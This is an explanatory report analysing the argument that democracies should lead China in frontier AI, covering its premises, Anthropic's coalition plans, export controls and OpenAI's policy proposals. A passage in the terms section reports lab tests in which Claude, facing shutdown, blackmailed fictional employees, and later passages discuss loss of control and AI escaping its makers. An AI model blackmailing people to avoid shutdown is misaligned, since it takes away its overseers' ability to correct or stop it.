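# Democratic leadership over China as a justification for frontier AI development

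## The argument and its premises

Since 2024, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have argued that democracies, especially the United States, must stay ahead of China in AI, and have given this as a reason for building such systems themselves. Some of these companies also warn that the systems could do catastrophic harm and that people could lose control of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds both views. He acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead of their authoritarian rivals.

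In this report, the leadership argument is the claim that developers in democracies should build frontier AI so that authoritarian states do not lead in it. Who builds a technology first matters most if the builder can control it, but the companies building frontier AI warn that perhaps nobody can control it. Whether someone can consistently believe both the argument and the warning depends on what the argument assumes.

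### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Amodei uses "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, so Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Other writers prefer the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at more or less every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any of them.

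Recursive self-improvement is AI designing and training its own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that does all of this autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. By September, Amodei was using it more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Recursive self-improvement matters to the leadership argument because it might let a small advantage widen by itself.

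Compute is the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls access to compute the most important ingredient in developing AI. American companies develop the best chips, so the US government can limit China's supply with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. A developer short of compute can partly make up for it through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this covertly through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then modify the model without restriction, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes,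 and so can remove its safeguards.

Misalignment means that an AI system has aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's laboratory, where Claude, facing a shutdown, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. Models from the other major developers often did the same. Loss of control is much worse, because people can no longer correct, contain or shut down the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. In such a case no one controls the system, so it makes no difference which country its developers came from.

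### Five premises and a conclusion

People usually make the argument without stating its assumptions. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz divides the American version into four theses and observes that people tend to debate only the last, that racing is the best US strategy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four premises, different from Mateusz's: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and other countries are racing or will. Both reconstructions are about what a state should do. A version for companies needs further premises about who would hold the technology and whether they could control it.

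1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, and China will not stop.
2. An authoritarian lead would be far worse than a democratic one.
3. Democracies and their companies are trustworthy enough to hold such a technology.
4. Building at the frontier, together with export controls, gains a lead and keeps it.
5. The leader can keep its AI under control, or a lead gives it time to learn how.

Therefore developers in democracies should build frontier AI.

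Premise 1 combines a claim about technology with a claim about China. Amodei thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. He also thinks that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Evidence that Chinese labs are working hard today does not settle this second claim, which is about what China would do if others stopped.

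How much the argument depends on China's choice varies with what a developer wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the racing view, represent it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer scores 4 and leaves the other with 0 (only the order of the numbers matters). On those payoffs racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so it hardly matters whether China would stop. If a developer would prefer that nobody raced, the 3 and the 4 switch places. Racing is then the better choice only if the other side races too, so the premise about China matters a great deal. Anthropic seems closer to this second position, having written, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier.

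The strength of premise 2 depends on how much power a lead confers. The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough for complete world domination. Mateusz thinks that both Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who wrote an influential essay on the subject in 2024, have something equivalent in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without such an advantage, the idea of a race makes much less sense, because there is no finish line (nobody runs a "GDP race") and the loser may catch up. Anthropic's policy paper also denies that there is a finish line and describes an ongoing contest. Amodei's fallback argument is that even if several powers balanced one another, each could still use AI to repress its own population. That would be a grave harm, but it is less clear how far a lead held by other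 countries would prevent it.

Someone could accept premise 2 and still reject premise 3, since "better than an authoritarian lead" is a low bar. Perhaps no government or company should have that much power. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse AI to seize power, democracies second and AI companies fourth, and wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, is much more pessimistic, arguing that if superintelligence gave a state a decisive military advantage over other states, it would also shift the balance of power inside that state, so a successful American project would itself threaten liberal democracy.

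Premise 4 is a claim about means. A lead is how far ahead one side's best AI is, usually measured in months. In May 2026 Anthropic reported estimates that the American lead was at least several months, and thought that 12 to 24 months might be possible if the US and its allies closed loopholes on chips and distillation. The premise relies on speeding up American development as well as slowing China's, but speeding up can partly defeat its own purpose, because each stronger American model gives Chinese labs a stronger model to distil. An American push may also provoke a Chinese one that would not otherwise have happened, which is one of Mateusz's main objections.

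Premise 5 could hold in two ways. First, the leader may simply manage to control what it builds. Amodei regards misalignment as a real risk but does not think it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be safe. Second, the leader could use part of its lead as a buffer, developing AI more slowly and safely while staying ahead. This works only if premise 4 is true and the leader actually uses the buffer.

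If neither route is open, the rest of the argument matters little. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider this possibility alongside the older dangers of arms races, defeat and war. A state with superintelligent AI might dominate other states, but an AI that escaped its makers' control might dominate them all, including the winner of the race.

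The conclusion that developers should build is weaker than the conclusion that they should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve "racing" for an actor whose main aim in AI development is to go faster and get there first. A developer could accept all five premises and build no faster than it must to stay ahead. The conclusion is also usually a moral one, since a democratic lead is supposed to be better for the world, including Chinese citizens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly attack a different view, that racing serves a nation's own interest.

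The premises also don't establish the conclusion unless the alternatives are worse or unavailable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2024 op-ed that "there is no third option" besides US-led AI and authoritarian AI (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). A slowdown that included China would be a third option, if anyone could arrange and verify it.

### Three arguments that are easily mistaken for it

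Anthropic has long also justified its existence by arguing that a company that cares about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to careless ones. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract recruits and customers, so competitors feel pressure to copy them. The careless rivals could all be American, so the mechanism, if it works at all, would work even if China had no AI industry. Amodei also says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This argument and the one about China both assume that somebody will build the technology anyway, and they share a difficulty. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence on the others when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

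A separate argument for building AI is based on its benefits. AI might cure diseases and greatly raise economic growth, and if so it is better, other things being equal, to have it sooner. This is a reason to build AI even without a rival, and it depends little on who gets there first, since a cure is useful wherever it is found. It can also be a reason for patience, because a catastrophe on the way would mean losing the benefits. In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons why a halt would be wrong: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and safe AI is possible. The first is central to the leadership argument, the second is the argument from benefits, and the third belongs to premise 5.

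The argument that the United States should win economically sounds the most like the leadership argument, but it can support the opposite policy. If the aim is to sell American technology and have the world depend on it, selling advanced chips to China may look like winning. Amodei rejects this reasoning, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, questions the economic case on its own terms, because AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. In practice, the two arguments overlap. Anthropic's policy paper, for instance, calls for exporting American AI widely, partly to deny Chinese firms a foothold.

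### Export controls do not require building faster

Companies often defend export controls and rapid development together, but supporting the first does not entail supporting the second. A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up its own work. Suppose a Chinese lab would reach some capability six months after an American one. If export controls delay the Chinese lab by a year, the gap becomes eighteen months. The American lab could then take an extra year and still get there six months ahead.

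Amodei's January essay presents export controls as a way to let democracies build more carefully. Someone who thinks it is too early for anyone to build powerful AI could also support these controls, because fewer developers would have the chips to build it. A company's record of lobbying for chip restrictions is therefore evidence that it wants China to go slower, but the claim that the company itself should go faster needs a separate argument.

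### Main texts, 2024 to December 2026

According to Mateusz, two 2024 essays, one by Aschenbrenner and one by Amodei, did the most to spread the case for racing. The list below includes both essays, later statements by developers, and three papers by critics (Katzke and Futerman; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum; Rendall and colleagues).

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*
- 25 July 2024: Sam Altman, op-ed in *The Washington Post*
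- October 2024: Dario Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*
- January 2025: Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*
- March 2025: OpenAI, proposals for the US AI Action Plan
- July 2025: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*
- 26 January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*
- 14 May 2026: Anthropic, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*
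- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- 10 August 2026: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, *The future is for everyone*
- 12 September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*
- October 2026: Rendall and colleagues, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*

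## Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's version of the leadership argument includes a plan that Amodei proposed in October 2024. It says democracies should form a coalition, get ahead in AI, keep the inputs away from their rivals and share the benefits with countries that join. He and the company have returned to the plan several times since, with larger ambitions for the lead and different terms for membership. Governments would have to carry out nearly all of the plan, so it isn't obvious how far it justifies a company in building frontier AI.

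### The entente of 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly describes the good AI could do, but he is less hopeful about peace and democracy than about health. He expects AI to help cure diseases more or less by its nature. In a conflict, though, it can help either side, and better surveillance and propaganda would be especially useful to autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states can't overpower them and they can prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

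His "current guess" at the best way to do this was an "entente strategy", which goes roughly as follows.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain for AI.
2. It scales up quickly, training ever larger models.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
4. It uses the resulting advantage to gain military superiority. This is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot.
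6. Its adversaries become isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain, which means giving up the competition, receiving the benefits and not having to fight a superior foe.

The advantage could be "just a temporary one", but Amodei hoped that democracies could make it durable. At best, the result would be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and it was easy to believe, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama did, that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He also thinks the world is heading for a second Cold War, and recalls that US policymakers wrongly expected free trade to liberalise China.

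Amodei's comparison with 1991 fits the outcome he wants better than his method, because the Soviet Union broke up rather than accepting a standing offer from a stronger coalition. Step 6 depends on a government such as China's staying in place and agreeing to remain permanently weaker in the technology he expects to matter most. He gives no example of a great power doing that, and he concedes that the strategy would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and pressure.

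In a footnote on the entente, Amodei credits RAND, an American research organisation, with a forthcoming paper of that title which "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". Readers sometimes treat the entente as a RAND strategy, but he cites no finding from the paper, and no RAND paper with that title appears to have come out since. In a rather different RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race to AGI as a serious danger to American security and look for ways to deter conflict over AI by making the United States more resilient.

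The essay also addresses a difficulty with the second premise, that a lead held by other countries might do little for people whose own government represses them. Amodei suggests that democracies with better AI could offer these people news and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold. He thinks better health and education should help too, because both make people less inclined to support authoritarian leaders. But he has much less confidence in this part of the essay than in the part on biology, and getting information past censors works only while their AI is clearly worse than the dissidents'. By January 2026 Amodei was recommending a more forceful approach, in which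 democracies' intelligence services would use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

None of the six steps is about whether the coalition can control its own AI. In October 2024, the month of Amodei's essay, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, writing that if the US and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". In fairness to Amodei, his essay describes what the world might look like if things go well. But later versions of the plan were policy proposals, and they kept the same steps.

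### From a temporary advantage to a commanding lead

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, apparently at low cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls had become even more important, though R1's apparent low cost could suggest that they were pointless.

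He argued that DeepSeek's costs were unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. He judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, to be somewhat worse than American models from about a year earlier, a gap equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. V3 would therefore have been on trend even if it had cost an eighth as much as those models. He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

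That left the question of whether China could get millions of chips, and Amodei described two worlds depending on the answer.

In Amodei's two-power ("bipolar") scenario, China gets the chips it needs, and both it and the United States have powerful AI. He doesn't expect this balance to be stable. China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base, so it might go from equality in AI to a lead in everything.

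In the one-power ("unipolar") world, China doesn't get the chips, and for a time only the United States and its allies have powerful AI. Amodei thought that, because AI can help build smarter AI, they might turn a temporary lead in AI into a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage".

The more ambitious language arrived only three months after the entente. The earlier essay had also hoped for a durable advantage, but the new one explained how AI improving AI could produce it, and made export controls the main factor in deciding between the two worlds. A footnote adds that the aim is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should be able to enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. That position is humane but awkward for the entente, because the coalition can't offer China those benefits as a reward for giving up the competition if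 China will get them anyway.

So far neither world has arrived. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper described China as very short of chips, but it reported estimates that put China's best models only several months or so behind. It blamed the small gap on smuggling, distillation, and the use of American chips in data centres outside China. Amodei's 2025 essay had set distillation aside and hadn't discussed renting chips abroad. It had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion. One of Anthropic's examples in 2026 is a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Amodei may yet be right that chips are decisive, since his forecast runs through 2027 and the largest training runs need the most chips. But a country short of chips can evidently stay close for longer than the two-worlds picture suggests.

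After the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a short statement calling the summit a missed opportunity and naming three topics for the next one: keeping democracies in the lead, the security risks of AI, and economic disruption. Under security risks, it mentioned "loss of control" and its own research showing that AI models can deceive their users. The statement didn't discuss whether trying to keep democracies ahead might make those risks worse.

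The May 2026 paper, *2028*, is the most detailed version of the plan. Anthropic divides the competition with China into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** whose models are the most capable.
- **Domestic adoption:** who puts AI to use most effectively in the economy and the state.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
- **Resilience:** who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

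Anthropic thinks model intelligence matters most but isn't enough, because China could still come out ahead with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic mentions resilience only briefly.

The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, the US has tightened export controls and obstructed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. American labs make a big advance that year, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, and Washington has enough leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In the bad version, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys them quickly, including in its cyber forces, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, offering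 cheap models that are good enough.

The gap in the bad scenario is about the same as the one Anthropic reported for May 2026. 2028 is worse because the models are much stronger and China has adopted them faster. Anthropic's introduction is more alarming, with Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but the scenario doesn't include that. Someone who thinks the present gap is tolerable would therefore need a further reason to fear the same gap in two years. Anthropic's reason is that close competition would push companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. This safety concern would also apply to close competition between two American companies.

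The two scenarios also leave out the possibilities that nobody controls the AI, that an American company uses a comfortable lead carelessly, and that Beijing responds to falling two years behind with something more dangerous than further competition.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line. Yet it also calls the competition "in large part a race for compute", and its reasons for urgency fit a race fairly well. It argues that more compute leads to better algorithms, increasingly so as AI takes over AI research, and that a lead attracts allies who strengthen it. It thinks people may look back on 2026 as the year America broke away. If advantages compound like that, an early lead could be close to final. But if the contest stays open, missing the opportunity in 2026 would matter much less than Anthropic implies.

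In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why he thinks the stakes are so high. He pictures a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on. If that country faced one three years behind in AI, he wrote, it "could be the equivalent of" Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

This is an illustration, and Amodei gives no calculation for the three years. Several centuries of engineering, metallurgy and industry separate a Marine from a swordsman. To open a comparable gap in three years, AI would have to speed up the design, manufacture and deployment of weapons, and the last two depend on factories and materials as well as intelligence. That is conceivable if AI runs the factories, but it is a much stronger claim than that the leader would have better software.

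The lead Anthropic wants, 12 to 24 months, is one third to two thirds of the gap that Amodei thinks could make an army helpless. A Chinese official who believed him would have a strong reason to build faster and to steal whatever China couldn't build. Amodei's account of what a lead is worth therefore makes the last step of the entente, in which the losing side accepts the bargain, less plausible.

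### Who may join, and on what terms

By June 2026 Amodei had dropped the word "entente" and was proposing a global coalition built around common values. It would try to draw in the rest of the world by making membership increasingly attractive and staying outside less so. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. They would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, recognise one another's standards for products such as AI-developed drugs, and help each other through employment crises.

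To join the coalition, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, such as banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending government purchases of bulk data about citizens from private companies. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, followed by "less naturally aligned" countries willing to meet the standards, and ideally every country.

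The 2024 coalition was also supposed to grow, but the conditions for joining have changed. Countries joining the entente were to support its strategy for promoting democracy, and adversaries were to stop competing. Countries joining the 2026 coalition would accept limits on their own use of AI. Amodei still wants the world's most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". By that wording, an authoritarian state with such protections might qualify. This is a much more modest goal than an eternal 1991, though it would still require the Chinese Communist Party to give up methods of control it already uses.

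When Amodei wrote the essay, a strict reading of the conditions for joining would have excluded the United States, which he expects to lead the coalition. US agencies could legally buy the bulk data in question, and the ban on domestic autonomous weapons was only his proposal. Applying the conditions to the United States as well would make the coalition more than a group of China's rivals, and other governments will notice if only applicants have to meet them.

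Cooperation on safety is the other real addition, since the 2024 list contained nothing about testing models or preventing accidents. The 2026 coalition would spread the regulation that Amodei wants in the United States, but only among its members. That regulation includes mandatory third-party tests for loss of control and a government power to block dangerous models. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, objects that an engineered pathogen or an AI out of control would threaten members and non-members alike. Rules against these dangers need inspectors where the danger is and the consent of the countries they bind, and a closed group is badly placed to get either.

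Ryan thinks Amodei has taken the wrong lesson from the nuclear age. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, but his remedy is essentially an alliance. The nuclear age also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, both designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan admits that inspection can fail politically. In 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He concludes that work on verifying AI rules should start early, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin it.

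This objection is a good one against a coalition meant to manage the risks of AI, because China is the most important country outside it and the one whose accidents its members could do least about. It's weaker against a military coalition. Nobody thinks NATO is pointless because Russia isn't a member. Amodei's coalition is meant to serve both purposes, and they conflict, because denying China chips gives it little reason to let inspectors see how it uses the ones it has. Anthropic replies in the *2028* paper that talks with China about safety go best when the US has a large lead, but gives no example. The weaker side could just as easily suspect that any limits would lock in its weakness. Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 discuss the harder question of a slowdown that includes China.

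### Advice to governments and the case for Anthropic

The *2028* paper ends with three requests. Anthropic wants policymakers to:

1. close the loopholes in export controls, which means stopping smuggling, restricting the use of American chips in foreign data centres, tightening the rules on chip-making equipment and paying for enforcement;
2. restrict Chinese labs' access to American models and deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal and by making it easier for companies to share information about them with each other and with the government;
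3. promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers don't become established first.

These are all tasks for the US government, and none involves training a better model. Governments would also do most of the work of the June coalition. The 2024 entente was to get ahead in three ways, and the only one that falls mainly to AI companies, "scaling quickly", isn't among the June principles.

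The requests would also be good for Anthropic's business. They would hold back its Chinese competitors, make its models harder to copy and help it sell abroad. They may still be right, but supporting them doesn't show that a company would make sacrifices for democratic leadership. The request about exports seems to conflict with what Amodei wrote a month later, when he complained that people treat AI as an instrument of trade policy, to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". The two are consistent if the exports are a means of building the coalition, but a company with sales targets can easily lose sight of that purpose.

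*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's long explanation of why it builds frontier models, justifies the work by the needs of safety research rather than by democratic leadership. It argues that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that much of the research requires more access than an outside customer gets, so Anthropic had to develop such models itself. It treats international competition as a danger, because races could lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". Anthropic also worried about accelerating AI progress. It generally kept its capabilities work unpublished for that reason, and it chose to use the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before deploying it publicly.

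Later texts come closer to saying that democracies need companies like Anthropic to build frontier AI. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail", and that export controls were not a way to avoid competing. A year later he wrote that Anthropic supplies AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the US and its allies so that democracies can resist autocracies. In the *2028* paper Anthropic wrote that "responsibly building a lead" increases "our ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere", though it's unclear whether "our" means America's or Anthropic's.

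The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

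The advice to governments partly supports building frontier AI. Export controls can hold China back, but they don't produce any models, so a coalition that wants to lead needs at least one strong developer. The plan is therefore a reason for at least one company in the democracies to keep building. Whether Anthropic in particular should build depends on what would happen if it didn't.

Amodei argues that one company's stopping would achieve little because others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". If he is right, one company's participation also achieves little. Suppose Anthropic has the best model in the world, eight months ahead of China's best and two months ahead of the next-best American company's. Without Anthropic, the American lead would be six months. It might be longer if Anthropic's researchers and chips went to other American companies, or if Chinese labs lost a valuable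 model to distil. It might be shorter if competition from Anthropic had been making the other American companies go faster.

Anthropic could reply that two months matter a great deal when AI is speeding up its own development, and that Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on who is first. That may be true, but the same reasoning would give every American company a reason to hurry, including those Anthropic considers careless, and hurrying would use up time that the lead was supposed to provide for safety.

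A more promising reply is that the world needs somebody to argue for the coalition, and that governments listen to companies at the frontier. Despite his criticism, Ryan takes Amodei's call for binding regulation seriously, partly because it comes from a developer with a strong commercial interest in avoiding regulation. This would be a reason for Anthropic to be at the frontier even if the company added nothing to the American lead. But it depends on governments following the advice, and in January 2026 Amodei reported that US policymakers had largely rejected what Anthropic had pushed for on both export controls and regulation. By June he found them "unusually open" to action, which he attributed to clear evidence of AI's risks, its early economic effects, and a public backlash against unregulated AI. Anthropic had supplied some of the evidence of risk by building Mythos Preview.

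## OpenAI's "democratic AI" and other developers' versions

OpenAI published its version of the leadership argument three months before Amodei proposed the entente. Altman, like Amodei, wanted a coalition led by the United States. But over the next two years OpenAI used the argument to support a much longer list of requests, some only loosely connected to China. By 2026 it also supported the kind of state safety law it had once described as an advantage for China. Google and Meta make shorter versions of the argument and use them to support different policies.

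### Altman's two futures

In his July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, Altman presented a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits around the world, and one in which nations or movements with different values use AI "to cement and expand their power". Ma reported that Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Altman warned that authoritarian states with a lead would force American companies to hand over user data, and would find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

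Axios (2024) quoted the four things that he thought the government and the industry had to get right:

1. **Security:** protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training data from hackers.
2. **Infrastructure:** building far more data centres and power plants.
3. **Commercial diplomacy:** making clear how the US will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code can go into data centres abroad.
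4. **Global norms:** creating new institutions, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or on ICANN, the body that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses.

Much of this would help OpenAI whatever China did. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said Altman wanted to make the AI sector a "national champion". Bade thought every emerging technology industry tells Washington it is essential to American power and should therefore get subsidies. The industry's self-interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

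### Are there only two options?

Each of Altman's two futures ties who leads to what the leader does, but these don't have to go together. An American company or government could lead and keep the power for itself, and a Chinese company could spread access widely, as DeepSeek did six months later when it let anyone download R1. Altman also leaves out futures in which several countries have similar AI, rivals agree on limits, or nobody controls the most powerful systems.

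Altman's fourth measure points to another option, an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Since the IAEA includes rivals as well as friends, such an agency would need China. ICANN is a better model for American leadership, because the US government created it and the rest of the world joined in, but it coordinates internet names and addresses and has never had to inspect anything dangerous.

More charitably, Altman may have meant that declining to choose amounts to choosing the second future, because authoritarian states will take the lead if the United States hesitates. This is a much better argument, but it's a forecast that depends on the first premise, that China will not stop. Putin's remark and China's 2030 target are evidence of ambition, but not evidence that either country could take the lead if the United States slowed down a little.

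Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't justify everything Altman asked for. Better security protects a lead at any speed of development. Building "significantly larger quantities" of infrastructure means choosing to go faster, and justifying that choice also requires the claim that the present lead is too small.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

The Trump administration asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy, in early 2025. OpenAI's answer came from its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), who wrote that the company was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He defined democratic AI by three principles:

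- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, if they follow "common-sense" safety standards and accept accountability when they don't;
- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states.

The third principle distinguishes a democracy from a dictatorship, while the first two have more to do with economic freedom. None of the three gives voters or legislatures a say in how companies develop AI. The principles restrain governments from amassing power but don't mention companies that might do the same. Elsewhere in the document, Lehane wanted to protect people's access to AGI from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy", although in a democracy elected representatives write most of those laws.

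Lehane judged DeepSeek's R1 "at best on par with several US models" and treated it mainly as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. He objected that Beijing could compel DeepSeek under Chinese law to alter its models or hand over user data, and argued that using the models in critical infrastructure was therefore as risky as using Huawei's equipment. He also said that the models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property.

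He then listed four strategic advantages for China. As an authoritarian state, it can marshal resources quickly, and it can use its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure to push its AI on other countries. American states were also proposing AI rules that would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and copyright law might restrict what American developers could train on while Chinese developers ignored the law.

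Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", testing models and sharing information about risks. In return, they would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and which the governor had vetoed. OpenAI was therefore using the danger from China to argue against a kind of rule meant partly to prevent loss of control. Lehane did not estimate how much SB 1047 or any other bill would have delayed an American developer.

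OpenAI wanted the government to protect training on copyrighted works as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unrestricted data and American ones lose fair use.

That is a very strong claim, and the document contains a reason to doubt it. Lehane also wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, a developer that loses half its resources falls back by a single doubling, which is a setback but hardly enough to lose a race. The rule is rough and may not capture all the ways data matters, and losing nearly all copyrighted text would be worse than losing half. But courts might instead require payment, in which case American companies would still have the data, at a higher price. Lehane didn't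 compare these possible outcomes.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that the Chinese Communist Party sees violating American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". He treats China's disregard for copyright both as a fault of authoritarian AI and as a reason to give American companies free access to the same works. OpenAI could reply that fair use is lawful and theft isn't. If that's right, its legal case succeeds without the argument about China. According to GZERO Media, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had noticed a similar irony in Altman's op-ed, where he worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it.

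**Exports.** Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of an existing rule on chip exports, with more countries in the top one.

- Tier I would contain allies and other countries that commit to democratic AI and are unlikely to let chips leak. They could buy American AI without national caps on compute, and would ban Huawei chips.
- Tier II would contain only countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements until they improved.
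- Tier III would contain China and a few countries aligned with it. They would get no access to democratic AI systems, and the controls on chips would stay and perhaps grow.

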